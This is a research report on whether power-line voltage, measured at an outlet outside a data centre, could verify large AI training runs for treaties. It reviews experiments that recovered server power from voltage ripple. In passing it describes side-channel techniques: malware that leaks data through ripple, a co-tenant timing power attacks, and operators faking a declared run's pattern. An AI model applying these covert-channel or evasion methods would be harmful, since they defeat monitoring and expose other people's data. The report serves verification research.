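# Verifying AI training from power-line voltage measured outside the facility

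## What is being measured, and why would anyone check AI training this way?

Every computer shares its power wiring with other equipment, so when the current it draws changes, the voltage on that wiring changes slightly too. A data centre training a large AI model draws a lot of current, often in a regular rhythm. Voltage-based verification of AI training is the idea, not yet a working method, that a verifier could record those small voltage changes at an outlet outside the data centre and use them to confirm that a training run is under way, and perhaps estimate its size. The verifier checks claims about AI training without relying on the word of the operator, which is the company or state that runs the data centre.

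Checking AI training would help verify compliance with a rule on large training runs, such as a treaty that caps them or a law that requires operators to disclose them. One policy goal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is to show that known data centres are not carrying out a run above an agreed size. The paper cites the EU AI Act and US Executive Order 14110 (since revoked) as policies that already use the size of a run as a proxy for risk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues from the history of arms control that extreme shared dangers can bring even rival powers to cooperate, but adds that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same.

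The simplest check would be to read the AI chips' own counters, which record how busy the chips are and how much memory they move, but the operator controls the chips and so could falsify the counters. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) therefore argues for sensors that are separate from the chip and measure a physical by-product of computing, such as heat, sound, radio emission or power. Power is the most closely tied to the computation, because every operation uses energy and the total energy therefore limits the total work. A sensor at a distant outlet extends the same reasoning to a verifier whom the operator will not let into the facility.

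### Training runs and their size

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. In each training step, the operator feeds in a batch of data, the chips calculate how each weight should change to improve the result, and they exchange those changes so that every copy of the model updates before the next batch. Parshall (2026) explains in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that developers prefer to put all the machines in one building because they must exchange updates so often. Newer methods let separate sites work alone for many steps between exchanges, but require some extra computation. Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests, without changing its weights.

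The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Computation lends itself to rules partly because people can count it, a point that the United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) makes in listing what a verifier could check now or soon, including how much computing power goes to training and how much to inference. Operations convert into chips and days by simple division. Parshall works through a run of 10²⁷ operations on the H100, an Nvidia chip with a rated speed, in the number format he assumes, of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed and the run lasts 740 days (about 6.4 × 10⁷ seconds), then

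10²⁷ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 6.4 × 10⁷) ≈ 19,800 chips.

Power use depends on the number of chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but with its share of the server it draws about 1 kilowatt in practice, or about 1.6 kilowatts including cooling, so 20,000 chips need about 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes. Twice as many chips would do the same work in half the time at twice the power. A power reading at one moment can therefore help estimate how many chips are running, but not the total computation, which also depends on how long they run and how well the software uses them.

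"Large" has no settled meaning. Baker and colleagues mean thousands of chips running for several months. The draft treaty that Parshall uses would require registration from about 16 H100s upward, and a cluster of that size draws only about 26 kilowatts. Parshall's 32-megawatt example draws more than a thousand times as much, so whether outside measurement works depends a good deal on which rule it is meant to help enforce.

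During training, the chips calculate together at high power, then wait together at lower power while they exchange updates, so the whole facility's draw rises and falls with each step. The rate at which this repeats is the training cadence. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put it at about once a second for large runs; the three small jobs whose power logs Parshall uses repeated every 10 to 16 seconds. Inference mostly lacks this pattern because requests arrive independently of one another. Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rented Oscillations*, model the sum of many such requests as a nearly constant load. Training does not always show the pattern either, since Alexakis and colleagues also measured a well-optimised training job on a single workstation card whose power hardly moved.

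### The electrical terms

Voltage pushes electricity through a circuit, current is the flow, and multiplying the two gives power. On the grid, both swing back and forth 50 or 60 times a second (50 or 60 hertz, or Hz), so engineers quote the RMS voltage, an effective value averaged over one or more cycles.

Wires and transformers resist the flow of current. For alternating current, this resistance is called impedance and is measured in ohms. Current times impedance gives the voltage lost along the way. Suppose two buildings are supplied through the same stretch of cable, which has an impedance of 0.1 ohm. If one of them draws 10 amperes more, the voltage at both drops by about 1 volt. A third building whose supply branches off before that stretch loses no voltage there. Only the impedance that the sensor and the data centre share matters, so the sensor's location is very important.

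High-voltage transmission lines carry power to substations. Medium-voltage lines called feeders run from the substations, and each feeder supplies many customers through smaller transformers. Power travels on three wires at once, called phases, whose voltages peak a third of a cycle apart. According to Parshall, a typical American feeder carries roughly 6 megawatts, or 2 on each phase. A data centre draws on all three phases, while an ordinary wall outlet usually gives access to one.

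A recorder's sampling rate is the number of readings it takes per second. To detect a repeating signal, it needs more than two readings per cycle. For a once-a-second cadence, that means only a little over two readings per second, which is a low rate. A slower recorder can show the signal at the wrong frequency. In an example from Kimpson and colleagues, a 0.9 Hz cadence sampled once a second appears at 0.1 Hz, so someone looking near 0.9 Hz would miss it. Averaging can also hide the signal. If a meter averages over a full second, each reading covers both the high and low phases of a one-second training step, and the two cancel.

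Ordinary grid equipment often fails to record fast changes, for reasons that have little to do with its sensors. Parshall notes that some modern electricity meters sample up to 32,000 times a second, then combine the samples into an energy total that they log every 15 minutes. Phasor measurement units, which grid companies use to monitor voltage, current and frequency at key points, filter out or misrepresent fast oscillations, according to the US Department of Energy. Recording the full waveform avoids that problem but strains storage and communication links, according to Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), whose study the department was summarising.

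An analyst can compute the recording's spectrum, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. Anything that repeats regularly produces a narrow peak, called a spectral line. A longer recording can separate lines that are closer together, and five minutes of data is enough to separate frequencies about 0.003 Hz apart. The rest of the recording is noise. Some of it comes from the instrument, but on a shared line more of it usually comes from other people's equipment. Parshall compared two meters on either side of a transformer on the Caltech campus and found that the load itself fluctuated 21 to 45 times as much as the meters disagreed, so a better meter would not have helped much there.

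Computing could leave three kinds of trace in the voltage. The first is voltage ripple, a small variation at roughly 40 to 150 kilohertz caused by fast switching inside power supplies. The second is a slow rise and fall in RMS voltage that follows the training cadence, repeating from about once a second to once every ten seconds or more. The third is distortion of the 50 or 60 Hz wave, which appears at whole multiples of that frequency, called harmonics, because power supplies do not draw current in a perfectly smooth wave.

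Ripple and cadence are different signals that are easy to confuse. Any modern desktop computer produces ripple, whatever it is doing. The ripple grows and shrinks with the power the machine draws, and only that slower change could reflect the cadence of a training run's steps. Their frequencies also differ by about five orders of magnitude, so detecting ripple across a building provides very little evidence about whether cadence can be detected across a town.

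### Where the sensor stands

A verifier could measure the voltage at an outlet in the same building. In *Your Noise, My Signal*, Shao, Islam and Ren (2020) used this method to read the ripple of desktop computers from up to 90 feet (27 metres) away, in a different room. They call the method indirect because the target's current never passes through the receiver, which reads only voltage. The verifier still needs permission to put the receiver in the building, or an existing right to be there, such as a tenant has in a shared data centre. Getting this access is most of the problem when the operator is hostile. Measuring from a neighbouring building may not work, since Shao and colleagues assume that filters typically separate the power networks of different buildings.

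The facility's own supply line is a better place to measure if the verifier can get access to it. A meter there reads current as well as voltage, so it gives the facility's power directly, without its neighbours' use mixed in. Kimpson and colleagues assume a meter that the verifier installs, owns and seals against tampering, which requires the operator's agreement or a government that can compel it. A utility could also hand over readings from its existing meters. Parshall notes that this raises legal and privacy questions in some jurisdictions, though in the United States the constitutional protection against searches is weaker for commercial customers than for households, and officials can sometimes use administrative warrants.

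That leaves an outlet or line elsewhere on the grid. Here, non-intrusive measurement means reading the voltage at such a point without entering the facility or passing the load's current through the sensor. It needs permission from whoever owns the outlet, but nothing from the operator. Private individuals already do this. In *Has Line-Frequency Timekeeping Become Less Reliable in the U.S.?*, Grosz (2026) describes months of recordings from his own power line, which he began out of curiosity about data centres. He records voltage every 5 seconds, which is too slow to detect a one-second cadence, and his spectrum stops at 1 kilohertz, which is far too low to show ripple. Faster equipment would not require any further consent.

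There is one direct measurement from outside a facility. Alexakis and colleagues, with permission, made part of a large supercomputer switch its load up and down once a second and measured the voltage in their laboratory, about a kilometre away on the same substation. The voltage swung by 0.2 volts at the same rate, which shows that a computing load can be detected from outside. However, the load was a clean square wave created for the experiment, it ran on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, and the experimenters knew when it began and what frequency to look for.

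*Verification methods for international AI agreements (2024)* lists energy monitoring among national technical means, the arms-control term for what a state can observe without the other side's cooperation. It lists data-centre inspections separately, as dependent on access. Measuring voltage at an outlet outside the facility only partly counts as national technical means. The outlet has to share enough of the grid with the facility, and if the facility is abroad, the verifier needs premises on the right part of the grid there.

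### Two claims to test

A verifier might want to know that a declared training run is taking place at the scale the operator gives, or that no larger run is taking place. Parshall borrows a similar distinction from arms control, where "correctness" means that identified chips are doing what the declaration says, and "completeness" means that no capable chips are missing from the account. Baker and colleagues divide completeness into two tasks, accounting for the use of known data centres and finding hidden ones. A sensor near a known facility can help with the first task, but not with the second unless it also happens to be near the hidden site.

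To confirm a declared run, the verifier looks for an expected pattern, such as a cadence that starts and stops when the operator said it would. An operator could try to fool this check by declaring a permitted run and imitating its pattern while the chips do something else. Kimpson and colleagues leave out loads that mimic training without doing any, because an operator who wants to hide a run gains nothing by faking one. That is sensible for hidden runs, but it doesn't cover a false declaration.

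Showing that no larger run is under way is harder. If a distant receiver picks up no training signal, there may be no training, or the signal may have faded on the way. The verifier can't tell which without knowing how small a run the receiver would have detected. An upper bound on total energy use would be stronger evidence. A facility meter can provide one, whereas voltage measured at an outlet must first be converted into power. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that power readings of any kind could reliably distinguish one type of work from another when the adversary is a well-resourced state, except perhaps with temporary access to the code.

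A detector can also report training when there is none, and the false-alarm rate is how often it does so. Kimpson and colleagues set this rate at 1% for each five-minute recording in their main tests, which use simulated power. At that rate, a detector that checked every five minutes of the day would raise about three false alarms daily at a facility that never trains anything, so a verifier would have to combine many recordings before accusing anyone.

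### A method from computer security

Outlet measurement grew out of computer-security research, where the person reading the voltage is the attacker. In *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, Islam and Ren (2018) showed on a prototype data centre that one tenant could track the others' power use through the shared voltage, with a correlation above 0.90. The tenant could then time an attack for when the facility was under most strain. Shao and colleagues used ripple to secretly send data out of office computers.

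Few people working on AI verification have taken measurements from an outlet outside the facility. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current that feeds the chip, and Kimpson and colleagues use a simulated facility meter. Parshall measures further up the grid, but with instruments that also measure current. The case for using an outside outlet therefore has to be pieced together from security experiments on voltage, studies of how training affects power draw, and measurements that grid engineers made for their own purposes.

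The results of Shao and colleagues do not apply perfectly to AI training, because in their experiments malware deliberately varied the computer's load to send data. Each block of data began with a known pattern that the receiver could use to adjust itself. A training run supplies no such pattern, although it does repeat itself for weeks or months.

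## How does a computer's workload show up in the voltage at another outlet?

A processor draws more current when it calculates than when it waits, and the computer's power supply in turn draws more from the shared wiring. This change lags behind the processor's demand because the supply contains capacitors that store energy and a control circuit that takes time to respond. On a Dell server, Shao and colleagues found that the current took 20 to 30 milliseconds to follow a sudden jump in processor load. When they stepped the load through four levels, the current had not settled after 66 milliseconds but had after 100. A training step lasting a second is slow enough to show up in the current despite this lag, but the individual operations within it, which take around a billionth of a second, are too fast.

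### The drop on a shared wire

Shao and colleagues write the voltage at the receiver's outlet as

V_r = V_S − I_0 R − Σ I_n R − I_r (R + R_r)

where

- V_r is the voltage at the receiver's outlet
- V_S is the voltage where power enters the building
- I_0 is the current of the computer of interest
- I_n is the current of each other device in the building, and Σ adds them all up
- I_r is the receiver's own current
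- R is the resistance of the wire that all these currents share
- R_r is the resistance of the wire that feeds only the receiver.

Suppose that V_S is 120 volts, R is 0.02 ohm and the other devices together draw 30 amperes. The receiver draws 0.01 ampere through a wire of 0.1 ohm. The computer is idling at 60 watts, which is 0.5 ampere. Then

V_r = 120 − 0.01 − 0.6 − 0.0012 = 119.3888 volts.

If the computer starts a heavy calculation and its power doubles to 120 watts, I_0 rises to 1 ampere and V_r falls by 10 millivolts, to 119.3788 volts. The receiver's own term is negligible, but the neighbours' term can be large. If someone switches on a kettle that draws 10 amperes, V_r falls by 200 millivolts, twenty times as much as it does for the calculation.

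To work out I_0 from V_r, a verifier would need to know everyone else's current and V_S, which is the bigger problem. In the slides for their 2018 paper, Islam and Ren put the grid's own variation at about 3 volts and the variation caused by the servers' load at about 10 millivolts, a ratio of 300 to 1. Shao and colleagues recorded the voltage at an outlet changing by more than 500 millivolts within a few minutes and by nearly 5 volts over a day. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the grid and the servers doesn't steady the voltage enough to help. According to Islam and Ren, even a modern one holds its output only to within 3%, or 3.6 volts on a 120-volt supply.

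The obvious method, treating a low voltage as a sign that the other tenants are using a lot of power, did worse in tests than picking moments at random. An attacker who could also measure V_S could solve this problem by subtracting one voltage from the other, which would cancel the grid's variation, but V_S is only available inside the operator's equipment.

This comparison is about the level of the voltage. A large load that switches on and off at a steady, known rate is easier to find, because an analyst can look at that one frequency and ignore the rest of the grid's variation. Alexakis and colleagues detected a supercomputer from a kilometre away using this method. To follow a single computer whose load changes irregularly, researchers have instead used the voltage ripple, which lies at frequencies where the grid itself produces almost no signal.

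### Where the ripple comes from

Computer chips run on direct current, so a power supply converts the alternating current from the wall. The simplest design feeds a capacitor that recharges only near the peak of each half-cycle, when the incoming voltage is higher than the capacitor's, so the supply draws current in short bursts. ON Semiconductor's *Power Factor Correction (PFC) Handbook* (2014) gives their typical length as 10 to 20% of the cycle, so the current during a burst must be 5 to 10 times the average.

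Bursts like these waste capacity on the grid. Engineers measure the waste with the power factor, which is the power a device actually uses divided by the product of its RMS voltage and RMS current. The power factor is 1 for a plain resistor and about 0.6 for the handbook's example of a supply without correction. At 0.6, a 300-watt computer draws as much RMS current as a 500-watt heater. The bursts also contain strong harmonics, which can interfere with other equipment.

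Regulators therefore limit the harmonics. The international standard IEC 61000-3-2, which applies in Europe and Japan, covers most equipment that draws 75 watts or more and sets limits up to the 39th harmonic. The American Energy Star label also requires power factor correction (PFC) in computers. A large coil can spread the current out enough to meet the harmonic limits, but it is heavy and, according to ON Semiconductor, can't reach the power factor of 0.9 that some newer rules require. Most power supplies use an active PFC circuit instead.

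The usual circuit has a coil, an electronic switch, a diode (a one-way valve for current) and a capacitor kept at about 380 volts. The current through the coil rises while the switch is closed. When the switch opens, the current flows through the diode into the capacitor and falls, because the capacitor's voltage is higher than the incoming voltage. A controller repeats this tens of thousands of times a second, adjusting how long the switch stays closed each time so that the average current follows the sine wave of the incoming voltage.

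The resulting current is a sine wave with small teeth, like the edge of a saw. At 70 kilohertz, each tooth lasts 14 microseconds, and nearly 1,200 of them fit into one cycle of the 60 Hz wave. This current produces a toothed voltage as it flows through the shared wire. The formula above still applies, but at such high frequencies R stands for an impedance that differs from the wire's resistance.

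The ripple survives partly because two sets of rules leave a gap between the frequencies they cover. The harmonic limits stop at the 39th harmonic, which is 2.34 kHz on a 60 Hz grid. The interference limits that Shao and colleagues cite for computers start at 150 kHz, and manufacturers fit a filter to meet them. PFC circuits typically switch at 40 to 150 kHz, which falls in the gap.

Shao and colleagues also measured a Microsoft laptop rated at 65 watts, which is below the threshold and so needs no correction. Its current had very strong harmonics but only background noise above 20 kilohertz. The ripple would also be missing from servers that receive direct current from a central converter, since they need no PFC circuit of their own. *Enabling Low-Cost Server Level Power Monitoring in Data Centers Using Conducted EMI* (Sen Gupta, Talukder and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a basic limit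 of its method, which estimates the power of individual servers from ripple.

Ripple is one kind of conducted emission, which is electrical noise that leaks from a device onto its power line. *PowerHammer* (2018) used such noise to send data out of a computer, but its receiver had to probe the power cables directly.

### Three ways of switching

The current in the coil can behave in three ways, which engineers call conduction modes.

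| Mode | Typical supply | Coil current in each switching cycle | Effect on the ripple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Above 300 watts | Never falls to zero | Small, at a nearly fixed frequency |
| Critical | Below 300 watts | Falls to zero, then rises again at once | Large, spread over many frequencies |
| Discontinuous | Below 300 watts | Falls to zero and stays there for a while | Large, with high peaks |

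Larger power supplies use continuous mode because it keeps the peak current down. *Power Factor Correction (PFC) Circuit Basics* (McDonald and Lough, 2020) gives a peak of 8.84 amperes in continuous mode and 17.49 amperes in critical mode for a 500-watt supply. Continuous mode also makes the ripple easier for a receiver to detect. The ripple is smaller, but all of it is close to one frequency, where it stands out from the noise. All seven computers that Shao and colleagues tested used continuous mode.

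Some larger supplies run two PFC circuits side by side, half a cycle apart, so that the current in one rises while the current in the other falls. McDonald and Lough show that the two ripples cancel completely when each switch is closed exactly half the time, and partly otherwise. Islam and Ren say servers drawing close to a kilowatt or more may use this arrangement, which produces lower and wider peaks in the spectrum. They expect these peaks to still grow with load, but they tested only supplies rated at 350 and 495 watts. This matters for AI training because a single H100 chip, with its share of the server, draws about a kilowatt. Shao, Islam, Sen Gupta and their colleagues tested no supplies rated above 850 watts.

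### How the ripple follows the load

According to Islam and Ren, ripple grows with load because a server that uses more power needs a taller current wave. The current then has to rise and fall faster within each switching cycle, which makes the teeth bigger. In their measurements, ripple did grow with load, though not always by much. For one 495-watt supply, the strength of the ripple rose steadily but by only a few percent as the server went from about 70 to 120 watts.

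The explanation has a gap. In continuous mode, the height of a tooth is

ΔI = V_in × D × T ÷ L

where V_in is the incoming voltage at that moment, D is the fraction of the cycle for which the switch is closed, T is the length of the cycle and L is the inductance of the coil, meaning how strongly it resists changes in current. D depends only on the ratio between the incoming and outgoing voltages. Nothing in the formula depends on the load, so an ideal supply would produce the same ripple at any power. Real supplies are not ideal. Many coils lose some inductance as the current through them grows, which makes the teeth taller, and at light load the current may drop to zero for part of each 60 Hz cycle. How much the ripple changes with load therefore depends on the design.

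Sen Gupta and colleagues found that the ripple responded to load differently in servers from two manufacturers. In their Lenovo servers, the ripple got several times stronger as power rose from 25 to 81 watts, while its frequency showed no relation to the load. In their Dell servers, the ripple's strength stayed the same as power rose from 127 to 235 watts, but its frequency fell by about 80 Hz out of roughly 69,700. A receiver that measured only the ripple's strength would therefore miss these changes in the Dell servers' load.

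Shao and colleagues kept only a band 60 Hz wide around the ripple from their Dell desktop. At low load the ripple moved to a frequency just outside that band, leaving almost nothing in it, so a change in frequency seems to have shown up as a change in strength. Their iMac's ripple was weaker at high load, whereas the ripple from most of the other machines was stronger. A receiver can cope with any of these patterns once it identifies which one applies to the power supply it is measuring.

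The frequency can also be slow to respond. When Sen Gupta and colleagues pushed a Dell server from idle to full power, their power estimate based on its frequency took nearly 30 minutes to catch up, whereas the estimate for a Lenovo server followed at once. The delay might come from parts warming up, though they do not give a cause. A signal this slow can't track training steps that repeat every second, so a verifier could read training cadence from ripple only if the power supplies' ripple responds quickly.

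### Recovering the load from the voltage

The receiver first has to remove the 60 Hz wave, which is thousands of times larger than the ripple. On a 120-volt outlet, the wave runs from about −170 to +170 volts. A digital recorder with 8-bit precision divides that range into 256 steps of about 1.3 volts each, which is far too coarse to register ripple of a few millivolts. Shao and colleagues therefore put a simple filter between the outlet and the recorder to block most of the signal below about 10 kHz. The recorder can then use its whole range for the small remaining signal. With a similar filter, Sen Gupta and colleagues found that 8-bit precision worked about as well as 14-bit.

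The receiver also has to take more than two readings per cycle of the ripple. That means more than 140,000 readings a second for ripple at 70 kilohertz, and more than 300,000 to cover everything up to 150 kilohertz. Shao and colleagues took 500,000 readings a second. Sen Gupta and colleagues took 200,000, which was enough for their servers, and found that faster sampling did not improve the results.

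The receiver then looks for the frequency of the supply it wants to follow. In the experiments of Shao and colleagues, it tried one band after another until the malware's known pattern came out correctly. A verifier can look instead for the recognisable shape of PFC ripple. Sen Gupta and colleagues describe a server's current as

i(t) = a₁ cos(2πf₀t) + a₂ cos(2πf₀t) cos(2πf_p t)

where f₀ is the grid frequency, f_p is the switching frequency, and a₁ and a₂ are the sizes of the main current and of the ripple. The second term contains both frequencies because the ripple swells and shrinks with the main wave. A standard identity turns that term into

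½ a₂ [cos(2π(f_p + f₀)t) + cos(2π(f_p − f₀)t)].

So each power supply produces two spectral lines, one 60 Hz above its switching frequency and one 60 Hz below. A supply that switches at 69,500 Hz produces lines at 69,440 and 69,560 Hz. Sen Gupta and colleagues confirmed the 120 Hz spacing on a Dell server, and their software searches for pairs of lines with exactly that spacing.

Once it has the frequency, the receiver discards everything outside a narrow band around it. For one Dell desktop, Shao and colleagues kept only 67.28 to 67.34 kilohertz. Almost nothing from the grid lies in that band, so V_S drops out of the formula, and so do the neighbours unless their supplies happen to switch at nearly the same rate. What remains is approximately

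Ṽ_r ≈ −Ĩ_0 R

where the tilde marks the part of each quantity that lies inside the band. The receiver's voltage now depends on one computer.

The filtered signal is still a fast oscillation, about 67,000 cycles a second, whose height changes slowly. In the last step, the receiver traces a smooth curve along the signal's peaks, called the envelope, and averages it over short intervals. Shao and colleagues used 33-millisecond intervals. A narrower band lets in less noise but blurs quick changes. A band 60 Hz wide cannot follow changes much faster than about a sixtieth of a second, but that is ample for tracking a training cadence. For power supplies whose frequency changes, like those in the Dell servers, the receiver tracks the position of the spectral lines instead of their height.

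An envelope rises and falls with the load but is not measured in watts, so Sen Gupta and colleagues convert it with a linear formula for each server. They fit the constants by comparing the ripple with readings from an existing meter that records the servers' total power, so they never have to switch a server off to calibrate. A verifier outside the facility would not have these readings unless the operator or the utility shared them.

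### Many supplies on one line

The method depends on power supplies switching at different frequencies. Even supplies of the same model do, because their coils and capacitors vary slightly in manufacturing. Sen Gupta and colleagues tested six Dell servers with power supplies of the same model, probably from the same production batch, and the supplies switched at between 69,548 and 70,113 Hz. Those in the four Lenovo servers ranged from 65,314 to 67,549 Hz. Shao and colleagues tested three identical supplies, which switched at about 66,720, 67,090 and 67,300 Hz.

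Each supply's frequency also drifts. Shao and colleagues saw it move at most 50 Hz within five seconds, and Islam and Ren saw it stay mostly within 100 Hz over two hours. The load causes part of the drift, as in the Dell servers, and temperature probably contributes by slightly changing the coils and capacitors. Since the band is only about 60 Hz wide, the receiver has to keep adjusting the band to follow the drift. After the first search, Shao and colleagues needed to check only about 500 Hz around the previous frequency.

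Frequency drift makes overlaps more likely. The ripple frequencies of two of the Dell servers were only 23 Hz apart, and those of other servers could cross as their loads changed. To tell the servers apart, Sen Gupta and colleagues also used the strength of each server's ripple, which stayed steady, and assumed that no server's power changes drastically within a second. When four computers sent data at once in Shao and colleagues' experiment, one whose band partly overlapped a neighbour's had 6.8% of its bits wrong, while the other three had 1.1% or less.

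Other electronics add their own lines to the voltage spectrum. *An In Depth Study into Using EMI Signatures for Appliance Identification* (2014) lists televisions, phone chargers, modems and compact fluorescent lamps among household devices with switching supplies. A computer's signal is therefore harder to pick out at an ordinary outlet than on a circuit that feeds only servers.

Shao and colleagues estimate that up to 200 computers could share the range from 50 to 150 kilohertz if each occupied 500 Hz and none overlapped. In a data centre full of identical servers, the signals would overlap heavily. If 1,000 power supplies of one model were spread over 1,000 Hz, neighbours would be 1 Hz apart on average while each drifted by tens of hertz, so no receiver could follow them individually with this method. Far fewer servers actually share a circuit, because transformers and separate phases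 divide a data centre into smaller networks. Sen Gupta and colleagues put the limit at around 200 servers for a typical unit.

A verifier interested in a whole training run doesn't need to tell individual servers apart. Islam and Ren tracked groups of servers by adding up all the ripple in a band about a kilohertz wide. They still had to treat each type of power supply separately, because different types produce different amounts of ripple at the same power. The servers in a training run mostly compute and wait at the same times, so their ripple should rise and fall together.

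The combined ripple grows more slowly than the load, however. The supplies do not switch in step, so their ripples partly cancel. The height of the combined ripple grows with the square root of the number of supplies, so 1,000 identical supplies produce ripple only about 32 times as high as one supply does. The voltage drops add directly because every supply follows the same 60 Hz wave, so 1,000 servers cause 1,000 times the drop of one. A larger facility therefore produces a larger voltage drop relative to its ripple, even before any ripple is lost on the way out of the building.

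### What the ripple can reveal

If a power supply responds quickly and the calibration is suitable, ripple shows how much power the supply is drawing from moment to moment. It can show when a machine starts work, when it pauses and whether its load repeats. If several servers share one power supply, as in some compact blade designs, the ripple shows only their combined power draw.

All of the computer's parts, including the processor, memory and fans, draw from the same supply, so the ripple at another outlet reflects their combined current over time and does not reveal what the machine is computing. Shao and colleagues varied the load with a program that calculated sines and cosines of random numbers. A program that trained a model and drew the same power at the same times would have produced the same ripple at the receiver's outlet.

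## What have experiments inside buildings shown?

In several published experiments, researchers have recovered a computer's changing power use from the voltage at another outlet in the same building. The largest experiment used 13 servers. In some experiments, researchers gave the receiver the pattern to look for in advance. In others, they gave it readings from a power meter, or recordings of the same programs running on a similar computer. A verifier outside a data centre might have none of this information, so the accuracy figures mean little unless the reader knows what information the receiver had.

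### Reading a known pattern

Shao and colleagues tested seven computers in four rooms across two buildings. A program on each computer switched the processor between heavy calculation, which stood for a 1, and idling, which stood for a 0. Each bit lasted 33 milliseconds on most of the machines. Every block of 100 bits began with 110010, which the receiver used to find the computer's ripple, locate the start of the block and set how strong the ripple had to be to count as a 1. The other 94 bits tested how accurately the receiver could read the signal, and random guessing would get about half of them wrong.

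| Computer | Rating of power supply | Distance between outlets | Bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell PowerEdge server | 495 watts | 90 feet | 0% |
| Dell OptiPlex | 300 watts | 55 feet | 0% |
| Dell XPS | 385 watts | 55 feet | 0% |
| Custom-built, Corsair supply | 850 watts | 55 feet | 8.1% |
| Apple iMac | 300 watts | 55 feet | 16% |
| Acer | 750 watts | 20 feet | 10.1% |
| Custom-built, EVGA supply | 850 watts | 15 feet | 9.2% |

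The iMac's power responds slowly to changes in load, so the researchers made each bit last 50 milliseconds. When they lengthened the bits to 100 milliseconds, only 2% were wrong.

Distance does not explain the errors. The two computers nearest to the receiver had 9 to 10% of their bits wrong, while the server 90 feet away in another room had none. The 1s and 0s were harder to tell apart at 90 feet than at 55, but not enough to cause errors. The machines with the largest power supplies all had errors and the three Dells had none, but seven machines are too few to tell whether the power supplies, the wiring or the neighbouring equipment made the difference.

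Four of the seven computers were in a shared laboratory with more than 30 other active desktops, so the wiring was not unusually free of electrical noise. The test in which four computers sent data at once also took place there.

Larger changes in power led to fewer errors. The OptiPlex has four processor cores, and the program made no errors when it loaded three or four of them. With two cores, 2.5% of the bits were wrong, and with one core, 8.9% were. Slowing the processor, which reduced its power, also raised the error rate. In a training run, the corresponding quantity is the swing, the difference between high and low power within one step. A run that draws a lot of power steadily could therefore be harder to recognise than a smaller run with a large swing.

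Shao and colleagues also ran other software on the OptiPlex while it was sending. Word processing and web browsing caused no errors, playing a video caused an error rate of 2.3%, and copying a large file caused 3.5%. Training a small model to recognise handwritten digits, which took about five minutes on the computer's ordinary processor, caused 1.67%. This was the closest the experiment came to AI training, but the training served only as interference with the sending program's signal. Shao and colleagues did not try to detect the training itself.

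Knowing the pattern made the receiver's task far easier than reading an unknown workload would be, but six matching bits are still weak evidence that a signal exists. Random noise matches a given six-bit sequence about once in 64 tries, and the receiver searched thousands of overlapping bands. Such weak evidence is acceptable when someone has arranged to send a message, because later blocks will confirm the match. A verifier, however, needs to know the false-alarm rate, which the table does not give because it counts only wrong bits in messages that a computer sent.

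Training does have an advantage over the malware's messages because it is slower and repeats. If a training step lasts one second and half of it is at high power, the high phase covers about fifteen of the 33-millisecond intervals. Averaging fifteen readings reduces random noise by a factor of about four. A verifier could also combine thousands of steps, but only if they are regular enough to line up.

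The researchers also tried putting equipment between the computer and the outlet. With a small uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the PowerEdge server's bits still all arrived correctly. This type of UPS passes grid power through until there is a fault, unlike designs that rebuild the current entirely. A commercial noise filter weakened the ripple by more than a factor of 10 but did not remove it.

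### Following ordinary work

Islam and Ren connected 13 Dell servers to one power distribution unit, which works like a heavy-duty power strip, to imitate a small data centre shared by four tenants. One tenant, with three servers, played the attacker. The other three tenants had ten servers between them, whose power use followed patterns taken from Facebook, Baidu and a log of jobs on shared research computers. Nobody sent a message during the experiment, and the attacker recorded the voltage for 12 hours without knowing these patterns.

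The tenants' servers had different types of power supply, so each tenant's ripple appeared in its own band, near 63, 66 or 70 kilohertz. The attacker added up the ripple in each band. The correlation between this total and the tenant's actual power was 0.98 for the first tenant, 0.97 for the second and 0.90 for the third, where 1 would mean the two curves had exactly the same shape.

This is better evidence for verification than the experiment with known patterns, because the tenants did nothing to help. But the receiver was on the same power distribution unit as the servers. The receiver also tracked power too slowly to show the steps of a training run. Islam and Ren calculated one spectrum for each second of voltage, and Shao and colleagues later described the method as giving an estimate about once a minute. Either rate would average together the high and low phases of a one-second step.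 Shorter intervals are possible, as the 33-millisecond bits show, but they make the measurements noisier.

A second limitation is that the method gives the shape of the power curve but not its scale in watts. The attacker divided each tenant's ripple by the highest value it had reached over a long period, such as a day, and then added the results. This shows when a tenant is close to its usual maximum, but not whether that maximum is 300 watts or 3,000. A verifier could use such a curve to check when a declared run started and stopped, but would need another measurement to set the scale and check the run's size.

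A high correlation also doesn't guarantee good decisions. The attacker looked for moments when the other tenants used so much power that its own servers could push the total above the 1,250-watt limit. To test this over a longer period, Islam and Ren cut their 12-hour recording into ten-minute pieces and shuffled copies of them into a simulated year, in which such moments made up 7.5% of the time. When the attacker limited its attacks to 10% of the time, it caught 64% of the opportunities, and half of its attacks succeeded. It missed some opportunities only because it waited between attacks to avoid suspicion. Without these waits, it could detect more than 80% of them.

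Succeeding half the time is much better than chance when opportunities are this rare, and it is good enough for an attacker, who loses little by failing. A verifier would need a more accurate method, because if it reported a violation of a treaty's power limit each time this one indicated a violation, about half of the reports would be wrong.

Sen Gupta and colleagues estimated each server's power in watts from voltage measured at one point. *Towards Server-Level Power Monitoring in Data Centers Using Single-Point Voltage Measurement*, an early version of the work by Gupta, Talukder and colleagues, tested two Dell servers for 18 hours and reported average errors of 2.38% and 3.11%. The full study in 2023 tested six Dell and four Lenovo servers for five days, with a recorder plugged into an outlet on their shared power distribution unit. Each server followed a different load pattern, based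 on records such as Google's traffic and requests to Wikipedia. The software made one estimate per second, and the average error for every server was below about 7%.

That figure makes the estimates look slightly better than they are, because a server uses a lot of power even when idle. For a Dell server drawing 200 watts, a 7% error is 14 watts. Power rose by only about 120 watts between idle and full load, so the error is roughly an eighth of the range that varies with workload. Web traffic also tends to rise and fall over hours, which probably helped the Dell estimates because they were slow to follow sudden changes.

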